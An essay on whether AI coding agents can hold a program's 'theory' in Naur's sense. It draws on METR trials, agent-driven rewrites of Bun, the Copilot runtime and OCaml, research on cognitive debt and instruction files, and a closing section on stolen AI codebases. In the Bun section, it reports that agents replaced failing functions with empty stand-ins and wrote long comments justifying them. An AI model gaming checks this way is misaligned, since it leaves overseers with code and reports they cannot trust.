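In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works, followed by attempts to confirm or refute them. When he debugs a program, he often races against one or more agents, and sometimes the agents win. He finds it hard to believe that anything could debug a million lines of code without building a theory.

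Goedecke admits that there are other explanations. An agent might be matching the program to similar ones in its training data, or forming a theory of one small area that is good enough for one change. Many such changes could then together do damage that would not be visible in any single one.

His own working habits suggest that this risk is real. He starts two or three agents at a time and rejects about 80% of what they produce almost at once, because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system. About half of the rest ends up in a change he submits, so he keeps roughly a tenth of the agents' output. These are one engineer's estimates of his own work, but he rejects the output for the same reason group A rejected group B's proposals, and he can do so only because he has a theory of the system to compare it with.

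Goedecke thinks the main problem is that an agent must rebuild its theory every time it starts, which puts it permanently in the position of Naur's new team. The comparison is a little unfair, since a new team needs months to learn a program and an agent may need minutes. Forgetting matters little if everything the agent needs is in the files, but it matters more if the knowledge comes from experience. A programmer who has spent two years on the payroll program remembers which requests caused trouble, while an agent that reads the same files every morning has that information only if somebody has written it down.

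### Context that nobody wrote down

Agents start with an advantage over many human successors in the first of Naur's three abilities, relating the program to the world. An agent that finds the odd fraction in the pension code can probably recognise the Canadian formula or look it up, while a programmer new to payroll might be stuck.

Some local knowledge may be missing from the program's text. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes old systems whose repositories no longer fully document how the program behaves, because other teams have come to depend on things recorded elsewhere or nowhere. Osmani warns that an unsupervised agent in such a codebase may produce something that works but has the wrong design.

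METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, came across the same problem in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

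Developers told METR that the models lacked important unwritten knowledge about the projects. The slowdown was also greater on the kinds of task that a developer already knew well. This fits Naur's argument, since people who already had the theory gained little from an assistant without it and had to spend time checking its output. But METR couldn't show that missing context was the main cause. The models were also unreliable, and the projects' high standards would have made any newcomer's first attempts hard to accept.

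METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

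The projects presumably had about as much unwritten context as before, so either the newer agents could infer more of it from the code, or they saved so much time on other things that it mattered less. The trial wasn't designed to distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to a team that takes over a program with nobody to ask, because an agent that infers the context is useful to them, while one that merely works fast still needs somebody to catch its mistakes. In METR's trials, that person was an expert on the project.

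### Good reasons and actual reasons

Naur also expected a programmer with the theory to be able to justify each part of the program. Language models are good at producing justifications. In 2025, Xiyu Zhou and colleagues gave five models 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, together with the decisions developers had made, and asked for the reasons. The models gave between 63% and 72% of the arguments that human experts had given, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's. Of the rest, between 64% and 69% were still helpful.

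A list like that would help somebody choosing a design today. It's less useful for finding out why an earlier team chose as it did, since the true reason may appear alongside several others that would have been just as sensible.

Newer models would no doubt score better, but no improvement in reading can recover reasons that nobody recorded. The AI company's training script, for example, has a gradient cap of 0.7. One team might have lowered it from 1.0 because of corrupted files, and another because of the batch size. If neither team wrote down its reason, the two could leave identical codebases, and no reader could tell from the files why the cap was lowered. An agent asked about the cap would probably reply that it keeps training stable, which is true in both cases but doesn't tell the successor whether the cap is still necessary.

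Like a human successor, an agent could experiment with the cap on small models. The results might give the new team a better reason for the cap than the old team had, though they wouldn't recover the old reason. Experiments can't replace some reasons, such as a promise to a customer.

### Changes that pass the tests

The last of Naur's abilities, changing the program well, is the hardest to measure, because a bad change can work perfectly at first. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes it showed them, all of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Some of the rejected changes had faults that the tests had missed, and others worked but fell short of the project's standards. The agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

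Two other benchmarks from early 2026 test agents over many changes. In SWE-CI, an agent works through a stretch of an existing project's history, on average 71 successive changes that took the original developers 233 days. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, managed more than half.

SlopCodeBench also examines code structure. Agents write a small program and then extend it several times as the requirements change, without being told how to organise the code. None of the 11 models completed any of the 20 problems from start to finish. In 80% of the runs, complexity became increasingly concentrated in a few overgrown functions, while comparable human projects stayed about the same. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but didn't stop the decline.

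These agents were extending their own code, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat somebody else's. All three studies also tested models older than Claude Fable 5, the model behind the most impressive rewrite of 2026, so their scores are already out of date. The more interesting finding is that code could pass its tests without fitting the program's design, much as in Naur's compiler.

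### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself over about a year, in a programming language called Zig. Zig leaves it to the programmer to free memory at the right moment, and mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. But Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig.

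Rewrites have a bad reputation partly because the old program keeps changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the original that the new version also needs. Sumner avoided this by finishing the Bun rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

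He first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and had it turn the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out and recorded when each piece of data could safely be freed. After a trial on three files, about 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. Two more agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to find reasons it was wrong.

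None of the code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then went through Bun's test suite until every test passed on six platforms. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices.

Sumner mostly watched and adjusted the process. The agents had been told to get the code to compile, and he found that they were taking this too literally by replacing functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. They were also adding long comments to defend these workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

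Bun belongs to Anthropic, which makes the model, so Sumner had an interest in a good result. But the new version is in wide use and has run inside Claude Code since June. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, searched his copy and found the names of 563 Rust files.

### Tests, the old program and its creator

Bun was unusually easy to check. Its test suite makes more than a million checks, and its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig version and the Rust one. The agents could also read the old code to see what every function should do, even in cases that no test covers.

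The port's 19 known regressions show how much depended on the tests. One arose because the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a sanity check. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is removed from the version that users get, so the step was missing there even though the development version worked. Another arose because an agent used a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded the new limit. In both cases the old code behaved correctly, but no test checked for that behaviour.

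Sumner's contribution is harder to estimate. Any experienced engineer might have noticed the empty stand-ins. Sumner's knowledge of the program must have helped more with the translation guide and with reading parts of the old and new code side by side.

His knowledge also limits what the port proves. He asked for a translation close enough to look machine-made so that his team could keep maintaining the program, and he says that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. If he is right, the team kept its theory even though agents replaced nearly every line of Zig. This fits Naur's view that a program's theory is held by the team. Bun was alive in Naur's sense both before and after the port, so the port is a poor test of whether agents can revive a dead program.

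### The Copilot runtime

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent is similar in this respect. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Agents turned the TypeScript original into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, said the rewrite took about $120,000 in model costs and three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

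Unlike Sumner, who replaced everything at once, Toub replaced one component at a time, and GitHub kept releasing new versions of the half-translated program. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review. A mistake in one batch could therefore be found before the agents built much on it.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, since Toub's teammates reviewed the work and wrote the parts that connect the runtime to other languages. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. So people who knew the old code were still involved here too, though they may know the new code less well.

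### Rewrites by outsiders

*A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes a better test. The programmer mbacarella had used the OCaml language for years without knowing its runtime well. The runtime, written in C, manages memory and executes programs. He reports translating it in about seven days with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent's first estimate was two to three years.

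He didn't have the authors' theory. He discovered that he had been wrong about something as basic as how OCaml stores a number, and he had never used a skip list, one of the runtime's data structures. He couldn't have reviewed roughly 40,000 lines of code, and he checked very few of them individually.

Instead, he made sure that errors would show. He and the agent translated one file at a time and ran all the tests after each step. A switch let them build the program with either the C or the Rust version of each file. The agent copied some lists of numbered constants with the wrong starting number, and once it carried on past a crash, assuming the original had the same fault. Mbacarella made it run the original, which did not crash. The finished runtime passed OCaml's own tests, unmodified. The OCaml compiler could also build itself using the new runtime, and the resulting compiler could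 build itself again with identical output.

So someone other than the program's creator could successfully supervise a translation, at least one a thirteenth the size of Bun's, by distrusting the agent at the right moments. Without such supervision, results can be much worse. When vjeux used one simple prompt to ask Claude to port a Pokémon program to Rust line by line, it produced thousands of lines that compiled, but it took many shortcuts.

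Mbacarella even recovered the reason for a design choice. He wondered why the authors had used a skip list when a tree would have been easier to write in Rust, and realised that several parts of a program can safely change a skip list at once without waiting for each other, which is very hard to do with a tree. This is a good reason and may well be the authors' own. He worked it out from the code and general knowledge, as Knuth would have expected.

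He couldn't take over the runtime's design. He kept the translation close to the C version so that he could carry over the OCaml team's future improvements, and he therefore still relies on that team to decide the runtime's direction.

Other outsiders have changed the design. In *Grit*, Chacon describes using agents to rewrite Git, the version control system that thousands of people built over 20 years. Chacon wanted a library that other programs could use, which the original doesn't offer. The result passes Git's entire test suite. At Cloudflare, an engineer and an agent rebuilt Next.js, a popular web framework that another company develops. Sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* reports that this took about a week and $1,100, and that the new version covered 94% of the framework's programming interface.

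| Program | Who directed the agents | What they checked against | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Its creator | Old code and a very large test suite | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days |
| Copilot runtime | An engineer working with its team | Old code, automated tests and human review | 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks |
| OCaml runtime | An outside user | Old code and OCaml's own tests | 40,000 lines | 7 days |
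| Next.js | An engineer at another company | Public documentation and tests | 94% of the interface | About a week |

The new Git and the Cloudflare project come closest to what Naur recommended for a dead program. Their makers set aside the old text and solved the problem from scratch, though they aimed to match the old program's behaviour. Naur expected this to cost no more than reviving the old program, and he was surely right, given the price of $1,100.

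None of these programs was dead, however. Git, OCaml and Next.js all have active developers, excellent documentation and years of public discussion, much of which was very probably in the models' training data. An agent porting OCaml may therefore draw on information that isn't in OCaml's files, but it would have no such information about a payroll program that one Canadian company had kept private for ten years.

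That is why sceptics aren't much impressed by these successes. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of one engineer translating a million lines of code in one month. He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines in a matter of months. Sumner's port ran at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so the speed is no longer far-fetched. But van Deursen has in mind the old systems of governments and banks, and few of those have both a million checks and their creator working on the translation.

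### What recovered behaviour is good for

People who play down the Bun port say that the agents had an old program to compare with. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, replies that this underrates the port, because AI can produce very sophisticated software whenever somebody builds a way to verify it and gives proper direction. That seems right, but building the verification requires knowing what the program should do, which is difficult for someone who has inherited it.

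As long as a program should keep doing what it has always done, anyone who can run the old version can find out what a new one should do. When the founder of the Ladybird web browser used agents to translate 25,000 lines of its JavaScript engine, he required output identical to the original's, byte for byte, as Willison reports. The payroll company could do the same even if it had no tests. It could have an agent run ten years of pay records through the old program, save the payslips, and reject any new version that produced different ones. A successor could then move the program to a new machine or language, or make small corrections and check that nothing else had changed.

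This method covers only the situations in the records, so a rule for employees who move from Quebec goes unchecked if the records include no such move. It also preserves mistakes. The agents that translated Bun copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and it went unnoticed until the limit on file names shrank.

A programmer has to know why code was written a certain way to tell a mistake from a decision. Suppose the payroll program rounds one deduction down where the official formula rounds to the nearest cent. An agent can find the discrepancy, reproduce it exactly and suggest plausible explanations. It may be a bug, or the company may have agreed to it with a union in 2017. A successor who wants to change it has to ask the finance department and, if nobody there remembers the reason, decide what the company wants now.

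Extending a program largely means making such decisions. The old program has never been used to pay anyone abroad, so it can't be used to check whether a German payslip is right. An agent can look up German tax law and could probably write a program that applies it. But whether the Canadian rounding rule should also apply in Germany depends on why the rule exists.

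## Who holds the theory of code written by AI agents?

A company may have nobody who can explain a rounding rule that a coding agent wrote for its payroll program, even if it still employs everyone who worked on the program. The agent kept nothing from the session in which it wrote the rule, and the engineer who accepted the change may never have read that line. If a person had written the rule, somebody would have known the reason for it at the time.

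### How much of the code agents write

AI companies have gone furthest in this direction. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code. But the number of lines is a fair measure of how much there is to understand, since someone would have to read them all to understand the code.

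These shares depend on what the company counts. In response to an earlier claim of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI had written only about half of the lines Anthropic merged. The share was probably closer to 90% when including useful one-off scripts.

Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that a team at OpenAI spent five months building a product with the company's agent, Codex, which wrote all of the code, tests and documentation in an estimated tenth of the usual time. A commentary, also titled *Harness Engineering*, puts the product at over a million lines. The engineers decided what Codex should build, but it's doubtful that anyone read all of the code in that time.

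### Three kinds of debt

Teams that use AI agents to write code may be losing their understanding of it. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, has done the most to popularise the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to change it.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software over a semester. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They hadn't written down their reasons either.

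By Naur's definition, the program was dead after two months, although all its authors were still there. Agents may have performed what Parnas called ignorant surgery, but Storey doesn't say how much of the code came from AI. Student projects also failed this way long before coding agents existed, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Storey distinguishes three debts by where they are found. Technical debt is in the code, for example when a programmer has typed the same tax rate in a dozen places. Cognitive debt is in people. The payroll company has some if nobody there knows which of the two official formulas the program uses. Intent debt is in the documents when they leave out something like the union agreement that explains why the program rounds a deduction down.

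An agent could probably gather the scattered tax rates into one place in an afternoon. It could also explain the formula, which would reduce the cognitive debt if people worked through the explanation. But it couldn't recover a forgotten union agreement, so Storey advises teams to record their intentions when they make decisions.

Storey relies heavily on Naur but disagrees with him about what can hold a theory. In a follow-up post, Storey says the theory is spread across people, documents, tests, conversations, tools and, increasingly, AI agents. If that's right, a team that understands less of its program could partly make up for this by writing more down.

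Some readers of Storey's first post objected that cognitive debt is just bad engineering, and that clear specifications, careful reviews and thorough tests would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but thinks AI has changed the incentives, because code now takes so little effort to produce that it can grow faster than anyone's understanding of it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, quotes an employee who has days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Another employee regrets that people no longer ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, because Claude is faster. Developers at Microsoft used to learn the reasons behind code from this sort of conversation.

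### What the experiments measured

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether people understand generated code less well than their own. They gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third.

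The researchers didn't tell participants that their understanding would be tested. They then planted four errors in each of a participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and timed the participant's search for them.

| Code | Errors found | Time spent searching | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
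| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. Participants finished the search about 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves than in code from the chatbot.

The chatbot was still worth using here. Participants took nearly 25 minutes to write a solution alone and under 15 with help, so they saved about ten minutes, then later lost half a minute and missed a few errors. But each solution was a single method, short enough for a developer to reread in full. Nobody can do that with a million lines, and we can't tell from the experiment how these losses grow with the size of the program.

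The chatbot also ran a small model with reasoning turned off, and participants had to copy its code over and often correct it. A good agent would have left them less to do, so they might have learned less. But Oertel and colleagues suggest that a stronger model might write code that is easier to understand because it is closer to what a developer expects.

Some of the difference probably came from memory rather than understanding. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. This advantage may fade within months, as the engineers at JetBrains believed. Among those who used the chatbot, participants who kept most of its lines and pasted in the task description instead of writing their own request took longer to find errors afterwards.

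Oertel and colleagues also summarise a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. The quiz tested knowledge of the library rather than of a program the developers had built, but somebody who doesn't know a library will also struggle to judge code that uses it.

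In another study they cite, which is closer to current practice, 54 students each built a website. Those who used a coding agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. But an experiment with 21 participants found no major difference in understanding between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it.

### What developers say about their own code

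Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from developers' own reports. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards. A developer could agree on the basis of one such problem, so we can't tell how much of their code they don't understand.

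Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers at work. Whatever their seniority, the developers tended to understand code if they had written it or if it followed their team's conventions. This is encouraging for teams that use agents, because an agent can follow those conventions. A payroll programmer who knows that every province has its own file, laid out the same way, can find their way around a new one that an agent wrote.

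*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 76 texts on the subject, most of them articles by practitioners. The typical complaint is that the code works and passes its tests, so nobody notices that they don't understand it until it breaks or has to be changed. One writer describes a ten-minute repair that turns into a four-hour investigation because no one knows the system any more. One proposal for preventing this is to have the agent quiz developers about its code and block the change until they can explain it.

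The review describes cognitive debt as seen by people who believe they have it, but does not measure how common it is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so they were unlikely to find teams that use agents without trouble. Storey is one of the researchers, and the number of texts peaked in the month after Storey's first post on the subject.

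### Writing things down for the next session

Many teams are writing more about their code because their agents don't retain information between sessions, even though people may be learning less about the code themselves. Most teams start with an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public codebases with such a file.

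A typical file lists the main folders, the commands for building and testing the program, and some rules. For the payroll program, it might tell the agent to put tax rates in one folder and nowhere else. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, illustrate such rules with "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it." A successor who had only the code would see that the program uses the moment library, and might well use it more. From the rule, they learn that the team wanted to get rid of it.

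Teams also write plans, and the developers Latif and colleagues observed had moved much of their planning into files that the agent reads automatically. OpenAI's team kept extending a knowledge base inside the codebase. Architects already record their larger decisions. In the focus group for *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), architects let AI draft these records but insisted on human judgement for the reasons. *Lore* (2026) proposes recording smaller decisions, such as why a function handles errors as it does, in the message that accompanies each change. Unlike a separate document, which can go out of date, the message stays attached to the change it explains.

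The fullest record is the transcript of an agent's session, which contains the engineer's requests, the agent's guesses, the commands it ran and the attempts that failed. If an agent had tried and failed to calculate all the payslips in parallel, the transcript would include the attempt even if nobody had thought it worth noting. But transcripts are long, and a team that doesn't store them with the code may lose them. One writer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues says that when a senior engineer leaves, their understanding survives in memory, notes and chat history, whereas the knowledge in an agent's session "is simply gone". Others recommend extracting the decisions from these conversations and saving only those.

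### Whether the files are true and useful

Ghimire and Damian checked instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects against the code. They estimate that 2.2% of the references to files and folders were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the projects' ordinary introductory pages. When code moved, developers corrected 61% of the outdated references, mostly in the same change. This is better than Parnas and Clements would have expected, perhaps because agents read these files every day, so a mistake may soon cause the team problems.

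Rules about the program's structure were less reliable. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already broke 33 on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. A successor can learn from such a rule what the team intended, which the code doesn't show, but an agent may assume the code already follows it. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents follow outdated files even when the code contradicts them.

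Experiments have found little sign that the files help agents solve more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues tried four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents solved 2.4% more tasks with the files than without, which could easily be chance. Files that the agents generated themselves didn't help either, and made the work at least 20% more expensive on average. The agents did follow instructions, using a particular tool 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and almost never if it didn't. But descriptions of the codebase didn't help them find the right files sooner, presumably because agents can look around for themselves.

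Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got similar results with two newer agents. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With only 17 tasks, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-percentage-point difference. Khatri found that when an agent narrowly failed, it usually lacked skill, not information about the project.

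The files did sometimes save time. One included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 23% sooner, although this result comes from only five tasks. Khatri also cites an earlier study in which instruction files reduced the agents' working time and the amount of text they produced.

Both experiments counted a change as successful if it passed the tests, so they don't settle whether written context can convey a program's theory. Group B's patches to the compiler would probably have passed too. Ghimire and Damian cite a more relevant experiment, in which a language model's code kept to the intended design better when the model had a document describing the architecture.

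The files in these experiments may also have contained few reasons for their instructions. Ghimire and Damian mention a survey of 22,854 popular codebases in which 74% of the instructions to agents had no stated reason. An agent can follow a rule about where tax rates belong without knowing the reason for it, but somebody who wants to extend the program needs the reason too. Many teams are therefore writing more without reducing their intent debt much.

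### What this means for outsiders

Suppose an agent picked the gradient cap of 0.7 in the AI company's training script, and the engineer only glanced at a graph before accepting it. If nobody saved the transcript, no one holds the theory of that line, and an outsider with a copy of the code knows nearly as much about the line as the company does.

The departure of a program's owners may then matter less, because they understood less of it to begin with. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues supports this only in part. Participants took 2.7 times as long to find an error in code they had never seen as in code they had written, and 2.1 times as long as in code they had produced with the chatbot. Generating the code instead of writing it therefore reduced the insiders' advantage but left most of it. This comparison slightly overstates that advantage, because the insiders had also spent time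 solving the problem behind their code, while participants had not been asked to solve the one behind the unseen code.

Applying this to a large codebase is guesswork. The owners' advantage over outsiders may be smaller where agents have written a million lines that no one has read. But the owners of a real program also know what they asked for, which customers complained and what has failed before, and the participants in the experiment had no such history. The owners' confusion also doesn't make the program any easier for an outsider to understand. It only narrows the gap between them, which helps the outsider compete with the owners but not extend the program.

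The other possible consequence is that a copy of a program's files contains more of the theory than it used to. Many teams write notes for their agents, and their descriptions of files and folders are mostly accurate. An outsider might be able to extend a program with the help of these notes, but this is an inference, and the lack of reasons in most of the notes counts against it.

The inference is more plausible for a team like OpenAI's, which leaves all the coding to agents. Each session starts with an agent that is new to the codebase and has to work from the files, so the team soon finds out what it forgot to write down. An outsider with an equally good agent could start from the same files. But when those files fall short, OpenAI's engineers can tell the agent what is missing, perhaps without adding it to the files. Finding out how much the engineers supply would require a capable team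 to take over such a codebase without them, which none of these studies tried.

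## How much of a stolen AI codebase could a thief run, change and extend?

A thief who copied an AI company's codebase would have the files but none of the engineers. Such a theft is a real risk. According to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026), security researchers used Claude to get into the repository in September 2026.

How far a thief gets depends partly on whether they want to run the code or only read it. To run stolen training code, they have to make it work on their own computers. If they read it for ideas, they look for the company's secret techniques and write their own versions, and they may never run the original.

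### Ideas that fit in a sentence

An idea from a stolen program can still be useful even if the program is dead in Naur's sense. Suppose a thief learns from the training code that the company saves its cleanest documents for the end of training. The thief can explain this to a colleague in one sentence, and the colleague can try it in their own training code within days. Neither has to know why the company's storage code is so strange.

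This is consistent with Naur, who was writing about the ability to change a particular program. An idea of this kind is more like Newton's second law, which Kuhn says students can apply only after practice. Engineers at other AI companies have already had the practice they need, on their own programs.

For a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how such algorithmic insights might leak. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism, for example, is central to today's language models but compact enough to leak in conversation at a party. The same insight also often exists in several forms, and a thief needs only one of them.

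They also cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 per year. A stolen technique that halves the computing power needed for training is therefore worth roughly eight months of the field's average progress. It is worth less if someone else is about to discover it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some advantages last only weeks.

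A thief also needs computing power, data and engineering talent to use a stolen training recipe, though a thief without them could sell the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure the impact of any theft. Their report is good evidence that ideas can leave a company without their authors, but we can't tell from it how far a thief would get with the rest of the code.

### What a training run needs besides the files

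The training script reads text from the company's storage, requests chips through the company's scheduling software and sends measurements to its monitoring system. A thief has to replace all three. The missing systems are easy to identify because the script stops with an error without them, as the payroll program did without its bank credentials.

The text itself is harder to replace. A thief can learn from the data preparation code how the company filters documents, but those documents may include licensed books or answers the company paid experts to write. The thief could run the same filter on other text, but a threshold that suits the company's documents may discard too many of the thief's.

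Training is also expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the computing in one model's final training run, a price people regarded as remarkably low.

Once the script runs, the thief has to check that it works properly. A programmer who inherits a payroll system can compare new payslips with last month's. But a model's error falls gradually during training, and a fault in the code may only make it fall a little more slowly. To notice this, the thief needs measurements from one of the company's own runs, which the company may well store separately from the code. A team that already trains large models could probably solve all these problems, but other teams would have to learn how to train models while learning the code.

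### A change that produces no error

Suppose the company trains on 10,000 chips, each processing four documents at a time. The training script averages the gradients from all 40,000 documents before it adjusts the model. A thief with 2,000 chips changes the number of chips in the settings, and the script runs.

Each average now covers only 8,000 documents. If the documents vary independently, the random part of the gradient is √5, or about 2.2, times as large as before. More gradients will exceed the cap of 0.7, which the company set to limit the effect of an occasional bad batch, so the cap may now shrink the gradients from many ordinary batches. The company also chose the size of each adjustment to suit the larger batch. Training may become slower or less stable, but the thief sees no error message, just as the payroll successor saw none after entering 5.60%.

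The safe change is to process five groups of 8,000 documents and combine their gradients before adjusting the model. Each adjustment then uses 40,000 documents again, though it takes about five times as long. To recognize this as the safe change, the thief must know that the batch size is part of the recipe and the number of chips is not. Most engineers who train large models know this, and a coding agent could point it out to those who don't.

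Other changes depend on facts that only the company knows. Some odd-looking code might avoid a fault in one type of chip, as Anthropic's workaround did, and a thief with different chips can't easily tell whether to keep it. Small test runs will reveal many mistakes, but some appear only in large models after weeks of computing.

### The experiments that failed

A thief who wants to build a better model than the company's has to decide what to try next. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has tested 200 changes to its recipe and kept 20. The current code contains those 20 and hardly any trace of the other 180. The thief's engineers read the same research papers as the company's, so they will have many of the same ideas. If 60 of their first 80 ideas are among the 180 that failed, three quarters of their experiments will repeat failures the company already knows about. The payroll successor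 had the same problem with parallel calculation, but repeating failed AI experiments costs much more.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its final training run left out earlier research and experiments with different designs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set that figure beside analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two aren't directly comparable, because a company uses its chips for many purposes. Still, the final run probably accounts for a small part of the cost of developing a training recipe.

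Not knowing about a failure can occasionally help a thief. The engineer who set the 0.7 cap suspected that corrupted files had caused the trouble at 1.0, but she never checked. A thief who has never heard of the trouble might try 1.0 and find that it works. The company's engineers could have tried it too, but people seldom repeat an experiment they remember as a failure.

### What happened after the Claude Code leak

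On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). According to *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, a competitor, version 2.1.88 of the public package included a debugging file that pointed to an unprotected archive. Anyone could download the archive, which held about 512,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files.

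These files made up only the agent program. They didn't include the Claude models or the code for training them.

Outsiders could soon run and modify the program. By 4 April, a developer had compiled a Korean-language list of projects that copied or rewrote it (*Claude Code 포크/재구현 오픈소스 프로젝트 전체 목록*, 2026). In one, somebody had restored the missing build steps so that users could build the original unchanged. Another, OpenClaude, was a modified copy that supported more than 200 models.

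Other programmers rewrote the agent in a different language, which also seemed legally safer. Code-sharing sites were removing copies of the source after copyright notices, but the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz argued that a rewrite broke no copyright, according to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*. The programmers behind the best-known rewrite, Claw Code, call it a clean-room project, which normally means they worked without looking at the original.

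Claw Code's developers kept a frank record of what their rewrite lacked. claw-code's *Parity Status* (2026) lists 48,599 lines of Rust by three authors after four days. The rewrite offered 40 tools to the original's 43, but several did much less. For example, the original had 18 modules for handling commands, and the main version of the rewrite had one. When the model tried to ask the user a question, the rewrite returned a placeholder. It also didn't yet shorten very long outputs or track costs accurately. The developers had quickly reproduced the list of features, which anyone can see in the code. Most of what was missing was the detailed work behind those features.

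### Did the copies keep pace?

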